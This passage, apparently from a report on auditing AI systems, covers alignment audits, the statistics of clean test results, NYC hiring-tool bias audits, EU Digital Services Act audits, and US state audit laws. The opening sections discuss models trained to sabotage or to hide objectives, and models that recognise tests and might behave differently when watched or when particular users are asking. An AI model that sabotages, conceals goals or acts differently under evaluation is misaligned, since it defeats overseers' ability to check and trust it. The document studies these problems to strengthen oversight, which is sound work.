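Some results are more encouraging. An agent described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not accuse either of the two harmless models. But nobody had trained those three models to conceal their sabotage.

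An auditor searching a model for hidden objectives should ask for samples of the training data and for unusual ways to query the model, including the right to write the first words of its answer. Even then, finding nothing proves little. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden objective, and the audit would detect it 58 per cent of the time if it existed and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still about 4.5 per cent.

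### What 300 clean trials prove

Many audit reports include a sentence such as "we observed no failures in 300 trials". Suppose an auditor sends a frontier model 300 requests for help with a biological weapon, and it refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The auditor looks for the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time:

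(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The clean result is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. At that rate, if people send the model 20,000 such requests a year, it could answer about 200 of them. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, the auditor would need roughly 30,000 trials without a failure.

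Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the auditor produced the 300 requests by rewording 30 requests ten times each, and the model treats every rewording alike, there are only 30 independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 9.5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the requests the model will get. Attackers don't choose requests at random, and they keep trying until one works, so a safeguards test needs people who search for weak points as well as a count of refusals.

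### Models that notice the test

The calculation doesn't hold if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a model fails on 5 per cent of real requests, but recognises nine tests out of ten and never fails those. Its failure rate under test is only 0.5 per cent, so it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If it could not recognise tests, the chance would be about one in five million. If it recognised every test, it would pass them all, and running more trials would not help.

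Models can detect that they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I think you're testing me", during a test of whether it would flatter a user's political opinions. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes that auditors with white-box access train a detector on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is in a test. If the detector does better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently during tests, but the auditor would still have to find out whether it does.

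In an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, models adapted to who seemed to be asking, which raises a similar problem. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, tested Claude under 280 user identities, split equally among well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

With the well-known AI people, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had just said was on average only 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. It also marked other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some individuals had a larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. When the researchers tried her name on 24 models from six families,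 22 reported lower confidence, though the drop was statistically significant for only 16.

A shift of 1.4 points would rarely change an auditor's verdict, and the study mostly measured models' descriptions of themselves, not their performance on critical tasks. The larger worry is that the effect seldom appears in a model's reasoning. The user's identity appeared in Claude's reasoning in fewer than 1 per cent of the main trials, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was the clear exception among recent models.

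Experts disagree about the remedy. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors have to sample a model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling random conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, so an auditor needs staged tests for harms that have not happened yet, and records of real use to check whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests. The audit report should also state which account and identity the auditors used.

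### Draft findings and corrections

Once the triage auditors know that the tool ranks patients on beta blockers too low, they should tell the hospital the same day, because the danger is too urgent to wait for the report. The other findings go into a draft, which the vendor and the hospital get perhaps two weeks to check.

The draft states that the tool ranked 12 of 300 urgent patients too low and that nine of the 12 took beta blockers. Suppose the vendor replies that one of the nine had stopped taking them a month earlier. That is a factual correction, so the auditors check the file and, if the vendor is right, change nine to eight. If the vendor also asks them to replace "dangerous" with "suboptimal", they should keep "dangerous" and print the vendor's objection. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the company's responses and send unresolved disputes to arbitration. Keeping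 every draft also helps, because a later reviewer can then see what changed after the vendor read it.

### What the report contains and who reads it

The table follows the contents Brundage and colleagues recommend, using the triage audit as the example. Some laws, including California's, prescribe their own contents.

| Part of the report | Triage example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The version in use at this hospital from March to May. The auditors did not examine the vendor's own security, because the budget did not cover it. |
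| Level of assurance | Reasonable assurance on ranking errors, limited assurance on how nurses use the tool |
| Conclusion | The tool ranks most urgent patients correctly but is dangerous for those on beta blockers. |
| Reasoning | It ranked 12 of 300 urgent patients too low, so the true rate is probably between 2 and 7 per cent. Eight of the 12 took beta blockers, and the tool never receives a list of medicines. |
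| Recommendations | Nurses rank these patients themselves until the vendor has retrained the tool. |
| Documentation | The sampling method, the test code and a list of evidence the team requested but did not get |

For a frontier developer, Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, the regulator. Other employees and government bodies could see a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. These limits are reasonable where the details could help somebody build a weapon. A report on a triage tool would contain few such details, so the hospital should publish nearly all of it, with a plain-language page for patients.

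Readers need to know where a redaction is and whether it matters. A note in the text can be short: "Four lines removed at the vendor's request (model design). The conclusion on beta blockers does not rest on them." The auditor should also say whether the marked gaps are the only important ones. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face incident, begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important. Where the redacted passages contain the best evidence, as in METR's later study of Anthropic, the auditor should mark the conclusion as one that readers can't check.

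### When a finding expires

An audit finding applies to a particular system at a particular time. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters like governance once or twice a year, checking again after a new release or a serious incident, and using automatic monitoring for anything that changes faster.

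The finding about ranking errors should lapse when the vendor updates the model or the hospital replaces its records system. The finding about how nurses use the tool might last a year, or until the department changes its shifts. Nobody has settled how large a change to an AI system requires a new audit, so the parties should agree on a trigger in advance. For example, the hospital could check 300 new urgent cases after every minor update and call the auditors back if the tool ranks more than 20 of them too low. If the error rate were still 4 per cent, that would happen by chance about one time in a hundred.

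The auditors should also return to test the repair rather than rely on the vendor's statement that the problem is fixed. If the retrained tool correctly ranks all of 60 urgent patients who take beta blockers, its error rate for such patients is probably below 5 per cent. A small department may need months to see that many, and until then its nurses should keep ranking these patients themselves.

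## What happened when audits became compulsory: New York hiring tools and EU platforms

Most of the audits described so far were optional, but New York City and the European Union now require some companies to have one every year. New York's law, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use hiring software. The EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines, whose first audit reports came out in November 2024. Under both laws, the company chooses and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest.

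### What New York requires

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose among applicants or decide promotions. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants in the city that it uses the tool. Applicants can ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer can usually refuse.

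To count as independent, the auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not require auditors to have a licence or training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, uses the law as its main example. It points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

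The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a person's conclusion. The hospital therefore needs an audit if its recruiters give the software's ranking the most weight, but not if they give it the same weight as references, even though the same software may reject the same nurses either way.

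The first version of the law would have put the duty on vendors, but the final version put it on employers. In *Code & conduct*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Groves (2024) attributes this change and the law's narrow definition of a tool to lobbying by large employers and software companies.

### Working out the impact ratio

Suppose the hospital is in New York and 500 people apply for its nursing jobs. The tool selects 90 of the 300 men and 42 of the 200 women, so the selection rates are 30 per cent and 21 per cent. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The men's ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. The auditor repeats the calculation for each race or ethnicity and for each combination of race and sex, which makes 23 ratios if every group is large enough.

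Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 154 of the men and 96 of the women score above the median. That is 51 per cent of the men and 48 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.94, which is close to parity. But if the hospital interviews only the top 50 applicants, and 12 of them are women, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.47.

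The law sets no minimum ratio, so the hospital can publish its 0.70 and keep using the tool. But under a federal rule of thumb, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so a rejected nurse could use the figure in court if the hospital publishes it to comply with the city's law.

The 0.70 is also imprecise. With so few applicants, the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.51 and 0.96. Missing data can matter even more, because many applicants decline to give their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. The table adds 100 applicants who left the question about sex blank, 30 of whom the tool selected.

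| Who the 100 applicants really are | Men's rate | Women's rate | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so the auditor leaves them out | 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
| All women | 30% | 24% | 0.80 |
| The 30 selected are men and the 70 rejected are women | 36% | 16% | 0.43 |
| The 30 selected are women and the 70 rejected are men | 24% | 31% | 0.78, with men now worse off |

The last two rows are extreme cases, but nothing in the published summary would rule them out.

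An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which here means fewer than ten people. The rule makes statistical sense, because in a small group one person can change the result from reassuring to alarming. If 12 Native American nurses apply and the tool selects three, their ratio is 0.83, and if it selects two, the ratio is 0.56. But when auditors use the rule, the smallest groups get no information, even if a tool treats them badly at every employer in the city.

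### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a search of 391 employers' websites by 155 Cornell University students in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The study recorded 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

We can't tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. An employer with no report might use no such software, never have heard of the law, or have decided that its tool was exempt. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so warehouses and restaurants may behave differently.

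Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but people in the audit business told the same research group that many tools, if not most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their work, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

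For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits, published in 44 reports and conducted by 11 organisations. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is mostly consistent with the earlier study, in which nine ratios in 386 were low. If low ratios occurred at that rate and fell at random, about 42 per cent of audits with all 23 ratios would contain at least one. All the low ratios in the 116 audits came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so an auditor who checked only sex would have missed every one.

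Gerchick and colleagues also found basic faults in the audits. In 54 per cent of them, some group had a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. The law requires disclosure of the date the employer first used the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86 per cent of the audits. Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data instead of data on real applicants. In some of these, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which would make any tool look fair because random scores favour no group.

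Even an audit that uses real data may rely on other employers' records, because employers that use the same tool can pool their data. One audit report prepared for NBC, which Groves reproduces, covers more than four million applicants. That is a good sample for judging the vendor's product, but an applicant to NBC can't tell from it how NBC uses the tool. Several employers posted what seemed to be the same results, all from one auditor.

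Missing data weakened most of the audits. In 83 per cent of them, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8, though they concede that this assumption is unlikely to hold. When they instead assigned these applicants to groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure was 28 per cent. The lower figure is more realistic, and it is still high enough that an employer should not call its tool unbiased based on such an audit.

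### What the auditors saw

The websites don't show why so few audits appeared, so Groves and her colleagues held 15 interviews with 17 practitioners and experts between June 2023 and January 2024. Many interviewees sold audits or related services, which gave them inside knowledge but also a reason to want stricter enforcement.

Auditors could do the arithmetic easily but had trouble getting the data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the records, and one auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get them. Many employers had never recorded applicants' race or sex, and some told the auditor that they therefore couldn't be biased. One company assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. Some auditors guessed race and sex from people's names, which the city's rules forbid.

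The term "independent auditor" covered several different jobs. Some firms prepared clients for an audit, some conducted it, some advised on fixing problems afterwards, and others certified that someone else had done the audit properly. The preparation firms that Groves interviewed did not also audit the same client, but she found no accepted standard that would have stopped a less careful firm from combining these jobs.

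Interviewees also explained why clients didn't publish bad results. Someone who had worked for a vendor said that a published ratio below 0.8 is "basically grounds for a lawsuit". The city can fine an employer between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500, while a discrimination case could cost much more. Some clients chose to wait and see whether the city would fine anybody, and not publishing cost them less as long as it didn't.

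Groves concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a robust audit system that made hiring fairer. By March 2024 she could find about 20 published audits in a city of some 200,000 employers, though nobody knows how many of them needed one. She also credits the law with giving auditors a standard test, and some auditors told her it had led clients to adopt better practices. These auditors sold the audits, but their claim is plausible, since a company that has to collect applicants' data for the first time may learn something from it.

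### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The most detailed account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt both work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

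The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's information line to complain about a hiring tool. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was advised to complain to the employer instead. Better call routing would help, but rejected applicants can complain only if they know that software was involved.

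The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations. The department had access to technical experts elsewhere in the city government but made little use of them.

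The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. The 32 names came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so the review could not have found employers that never had an audit.

The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its methods were unlikely to find any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints, consult the technical experts and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

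Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (August 2026) still advised employers to prepare for the same yearly audit, public summary and notice, and warned that enforcement could tighten quickly. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and employment decision tools affect employees. The study's value will depend partly on whether it also covers applicants the tools rejected, since they never became employees. Connecticut borrowed parts of New York's approach for a law that takes effect in October 2027, which requires notices to applicants but not a bias audit.

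### The yearly audit of a large platform

The European Commission decides which companies the Digital Services Act's audit rules apply to, rather than leaving it to the companies. It designates any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 37 then requires the company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

The auditor checks whether the service has met its duties under the Act. Some duties are fairly concrete, such as telling users why the platform removed their post, but others are very broad. Under Article 34 a platform must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, which include illegal content and damage to fundamental rights or elections, and under Article 35 it must reduce those risks.

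Article 37 sets more detailed rules on independence than New York does. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, and must agree not to sell them in the following year. The fee can't depend on the result. No firm may audit the same service for more than ten consecutive years, a generous limit. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions.

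A delegated regulation, a more detailed law that the Commission makes under the Act, sets out the audit method. Terzis and colleagues note that the auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", and Hartmann and colleagues list three risks around which the auditor must plan the work. Inherent risk is the chance that the platform would break a duty if it had no safeguards, control risk is the chance that its own checks would fail to prevent or catch the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would miss it too. Accountants often multiply the three, so risks of 50, 20 and 10 per cent give a 1 per cent chance of an undetected breach. The result depends on the accuracy of the estimates, and nobody has a long record of platform failures from which to estimate how often a recommendation system will harm teenagers.

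The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it isn't positive, Article 37, as reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires the auditor to recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to set out what it will do or explain why it won't follow the advice. An auditor who can't reach an opinion must explain why.

### Three rounds of reports

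Large accounting firms did much of the auditing. In the first round, which covered 19 services, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, Google Search and Pinterest, and KPMG audited TikTok. Every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), an article by three KPMG employees.

That is a much harsher record than New York's, and it suggests that auditors paid by the company they audit will report at least some breaches. But a report with one negative conclusion about a missing form counts the same in this tally as a report with twenty serious ones. The auditors also checked dozens of duties at each service, so a report with no negative conclusions would have been surprising.

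The second round of audit reports came out in late November and early December 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 21 platforms and two search engines. Auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation, the work of deciding which posts to remove, than on any other area. KPMG was comparing its own audits with its competitors', so an independent count would be useful.

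The third round of reports was available by 1 December 2026, when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described such documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, built a library that an AI assistant can search across companies and years, with page references to the originals. New York has no comparable library, and some employers there replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so Gerchick and colleagues had to save their own copies. Even with a searchable library, there is still a lot to read. KPMG's comparison of the second round appeared about two months after the reports.

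The audits will soon reach general-purpose AI. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Roblox and Reddit as very large platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They have until the end of December to comply (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). The first group of services published their audits about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in spring 2028, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the models it describes.

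### What the critics found

Before the first reports appeared, Terzis and colleagues warned that traditional audit firms might reduce ambitious research methods to standard procedures, or lose them through subcontracting and tight deadlines. *Beyond the Checkbox* later gave this warning some support by criticizing the audits for lacking good ways to test algorithms in use. The paper is based on only four first-round reports, but they include those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which are among the most important services.

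*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) concentrates on how auditors sample a platform's content and judge whether it is legal, both of which are difficult. If an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen posts and finds nothing illegal, as many as one post in a thousand could still be illegal, or 100,000 a day on a platform with 100 million new daily posts. A larger sample would help, but someone with legal training has to read each post, and its legality may differ between Germany and Ireland. Sampling only the posts that users have reported is cheaper and shows how quickly moderators respond, but it reveals nothing about illegal posts that nobody reported.

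*Auditing Recommender Systems* proposes building the audit around risk scenarios, which would make the broad duties easier to test. One scenario might be a 14-year-old who watches a few dieting videos. The auditor could create fifty accounts that behave as she would and count how many more such videos the platform recommends over a month, though someone would still have to decide what number is too high.

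The sharpest criticism concerns X, formerly Twitter. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than other auditors and made unfavourable findings on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then switched to BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) treats the switch as a way of avoiding FTI's recommendations, and asks how seriously the Commission takes the audits.

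X may have had other reasons for replacing FTI, such as price. But Article 37 allows a platform to change auditors every year, and other audit firms will have noticed that FTI was replaced after a critical report. Requiring a platform to keep its auditor for three years, or to get the Commission's consent to a change, would make it harder for the platform to punish an auditor for criticism.

### Auditors' findings and the Commission's

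The Commission's own investigations provide a rough check on the auditors. In December 2025 it found for the first time that a platform had broken the Act, and fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In hindsight, FTI's criticism of X therefore looks more justified than X's decision to replace FTI, even if FTI and the Commission did not agree on every point.

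Elsewhere, auditors and regulators seem to focus on different issues. Auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation. Regulators focus on systemic risk under Articles 34 and 35, with growing pressure over the protection of minors and access for researchers, according to KPMG. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, also highlights children's safety and addictive design. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act, two years after KPMG's first audit of TikTok appeared.

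One explanation is that auditors can more easily prove that a platform failed to send a required notice than that its design is addictive. They may then report many small breaches and miss a large one. The evidence doesn't settle this. Content moderation involves many separate duties, which gives auditors more chances to find fault, and the Commission focuses its investigations on the most serious suspicions. Its preliminary findings are also not final, since the platform can still respond. A better test would compare each final Commission decision on a duty with the auditor's conclusion about the same duty for the same period.

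### How the two laws compare

| | New York's Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | In practice, the employer | The Commission, from the number of users |
| What the auditor checks | Selection or scoring rates by race and sex | Each of the platform's duties, some of them vague |
| Access to data | No right to the vendor's records | A right to all relevant data and premises |
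| Who chooses the auditor | The employer | The platform |
| Where the public finds the report | Somewhere on the employer's website | In the platform's yearly publications |
| Largest penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | 6 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover |

The difference in scope probably matters most. New York can't tell which audits are missing, because no one has a list of employers that should have been audited. The Commission has such a list, so when the second round of reports came out, Compact could name the two services without one, Temu and the pornography site XNXX. A city could get much of the same benefit by requiring every large employer to file a one-page statement each year naming its hiring software and explaining any claim to be exempt.

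New York requires auditors to answer a precise question, which makes their results easier to check. Anyone can confirm that 42 divided by 200 is 21 per cent, and Gerchick and colleagues caught many errors by checking figures in this way. Few outsiders could check an auditor's conclusion that an EU platform assessed its risks "diligently". The EU makes up for some of this by giving auditors stronger rights of access, but readers of the public report can't see all the evidence that auditors can.

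Neither law prevents a company from dropping an auditor it dislikes. The EU's much larger penalties make it riskier to ignore an auditor's findings there than in New York, if the Commission reads the findings and acts on them. In New York, the most damaging reports may never have reached the regulator.

### Whether the audits prevented any harm

After more than three years of audits in New York and three rounds in the EU, nobody knows how many job applicants the audits protected from discrimination, or how many teenagers they protected from harm. New York had no measure of bias in hiring software before the law took effect, and the later figures come from employers that chose to publish them. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city, which could have helped or hurt applicants, depending on whether its recruiters were fairer than the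 software. In the EU, every very large platform must be audited, so there is no similar unaudited group for comparison, and platforms also change their products in response to lawsuits, press coverage and the Commission.

Lawmakers could have designed these rules to test whether audits work, and still can when they extend them. A city that wanted to audit 200 vendors could randomly choose 100 to audit first and leave the rest until the following year. During that year, researchers could send matched applications to employers that use each vendor's software and compare how often equally qualified applicants from different groups get an interview. If the gap between groups narrowed more among the audited vendors, researchers could attribute the difference to the audits. The EU can't easily delay audits for half of its platforms, but the Commission is collecting evidence for an evaluation of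 the Act (*Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*). It could at least ask each platform to list the changes it made because of an auditor's recommendation, and have outside researchers measure what users saw before and after each change.

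## Laws and pledges that require auditors and decide who may be one

Some of the auditors of New York's hiring tools produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. The city never required auditors to hold a licence, so it has none to revoke. The DRCF, a forum of the UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, had described this weakness in its 2022 discussion paper *Auditing algorithms*. The regulators found that outside heavily regulated fields such as health and aviation, auditors could enter the market "without any assurance of their quality". They added that without agreed standards, an audit can offer advice but not assurance.

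People consulted by the DRCF complained that auditors often lacked access to systems and that organisations did too little after a bad audit result. The DRCF raised the idea of regulators accrediting auditors, but only for debate.

Lawmakers have since written rules that make companies hire an auditor, and separate rules on who may be one. Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire auditors, but has no register of people qualified to do the work. California will have a register, but doesn't require frontier developers to hire anyone on it.

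### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and their group had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

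The auditor mostly checks whether the developer keeps its own written promises. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident by helping to make a weapon, acting criminally without human oversight or escaping control. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

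Suppose a developer promises in its framework to delay the release of any model that scores above 60 on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the test and acted on the result. The developer would still comply if outside biologists thought 40 was a safer limit, because the Act sets no limit of its own. The developer could also raise the limit to 80 if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

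The audit also leaves out some of the developer's duties. It covers the section of the Act on frameworks and published reports, but not the section that requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. An auditor could therefore complete the audit without checking whether the developer reported every incident on time.

The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define a financial interest or set a minimum, so a few shares in the developer might disqualify a large audit firm. It also doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped to design, although accepted auditing standards generally do. No official has to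 approve the developer's choice of auditor in advance.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. New York's bias auditors had much weaker access, with no right to a vendor's records. However, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions help protect secrets, but a second firm would have trouble repeating the work if the first couldn't keep its evidence.

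The report must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and be signed by the lead auditor. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get access on request, but "with redactions", so the officials who enforce the law may see no more than the public does. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation.

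A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Skadden. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough frontier audit costs $1 million or more. The first fine would therefore be about as much as the cost of the audit, and a developer's main reason to comply would be to avoid the embarrassment of being caught.

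### What California and New York ask for instead

Illinois modelled most of its Act on two earlier laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Neither law requires an outside audit, but both require large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

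Ziosi and her co-authors describe the Californian approach as "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. But before Illinois enacted its law, the law firm Akerman wrote that neither California nor New York yet had a clear mechanism for checking whether a developer follows its own framework.

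The case for California's caution is that AI changes quickly, so a premature audit rule could lock in poor methods. Disclosure also produces evidence that later laws can use. But an official can learn only what the developer promised from a framework, and has to rely on incident reports or a whistleblower to learn what it did. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a wider shift from self-reporting to independent verification. Disclosure and audits can work together, because the auditor in Illinois needs a published framework to check.

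### The White House accord

Six AI companies have promised to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page agreement that they and President Trump signed on 29 September. Under the agreement, each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should each check that the controls work. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the faults.

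The accord gave no dates. In December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan lists them.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
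| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee | End of January 2027 |

The auditor still has no deadline, and the companies only "aim" to convene the board committee, so the auditor might finish before there is a committee to report to.

The accord doesn't say who counts as an auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it sets no qualifications, doesn't define independence and has no rule on conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise by giving a team of eight specialists six months and full access, or by paying a former consultant to review a single policy for two weeks. Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she stands to gain from the stricter rules she recommends, but her description of what the accord omits is accurate.

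The pledge is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The Illinois Act may add some legal pressure in the meantime, because it forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company that falsely claimed to have had an independent audit could then violate it, although a company that admitted missing the deadline would not.

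Signatories could still use the accord to prepare for the Illinois duty. Skadden suggests that developers run a trial audit before that duty begins. A signatory that had its first auditor apply the Illinois rules, and published the report, would learn where its records were poor while mistakes still had smaller consequences.

### California's register of auditors

California instead sets rules for auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in the state must register with the Government Operations Agency. The law defines such an audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an organisation needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An outsider who tests a public face-recognition product for a research paper would presumably not need to register, which is sensible, since Gender Shades needed no permission.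 But a firm might also avoid the law by describing its work as a test of accuracy.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and files its contact details, any certifications it holds, the California laws it audits against and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It must also submit its standard operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. Registration requires no exam or minimum experience. The agency publishes the information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

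The rules on conduct are stricter than the entry requirements. An auditor may not review its own work, so the firm that designed a vendor's fairness controls can't audit them. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a job at the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. A former head of safety could therefore audit her old department once 12 months had passed, while a former salesperson without such responsibility could join an audit immediately. The audit team must collectively have the knowledge and skills the audit needs.

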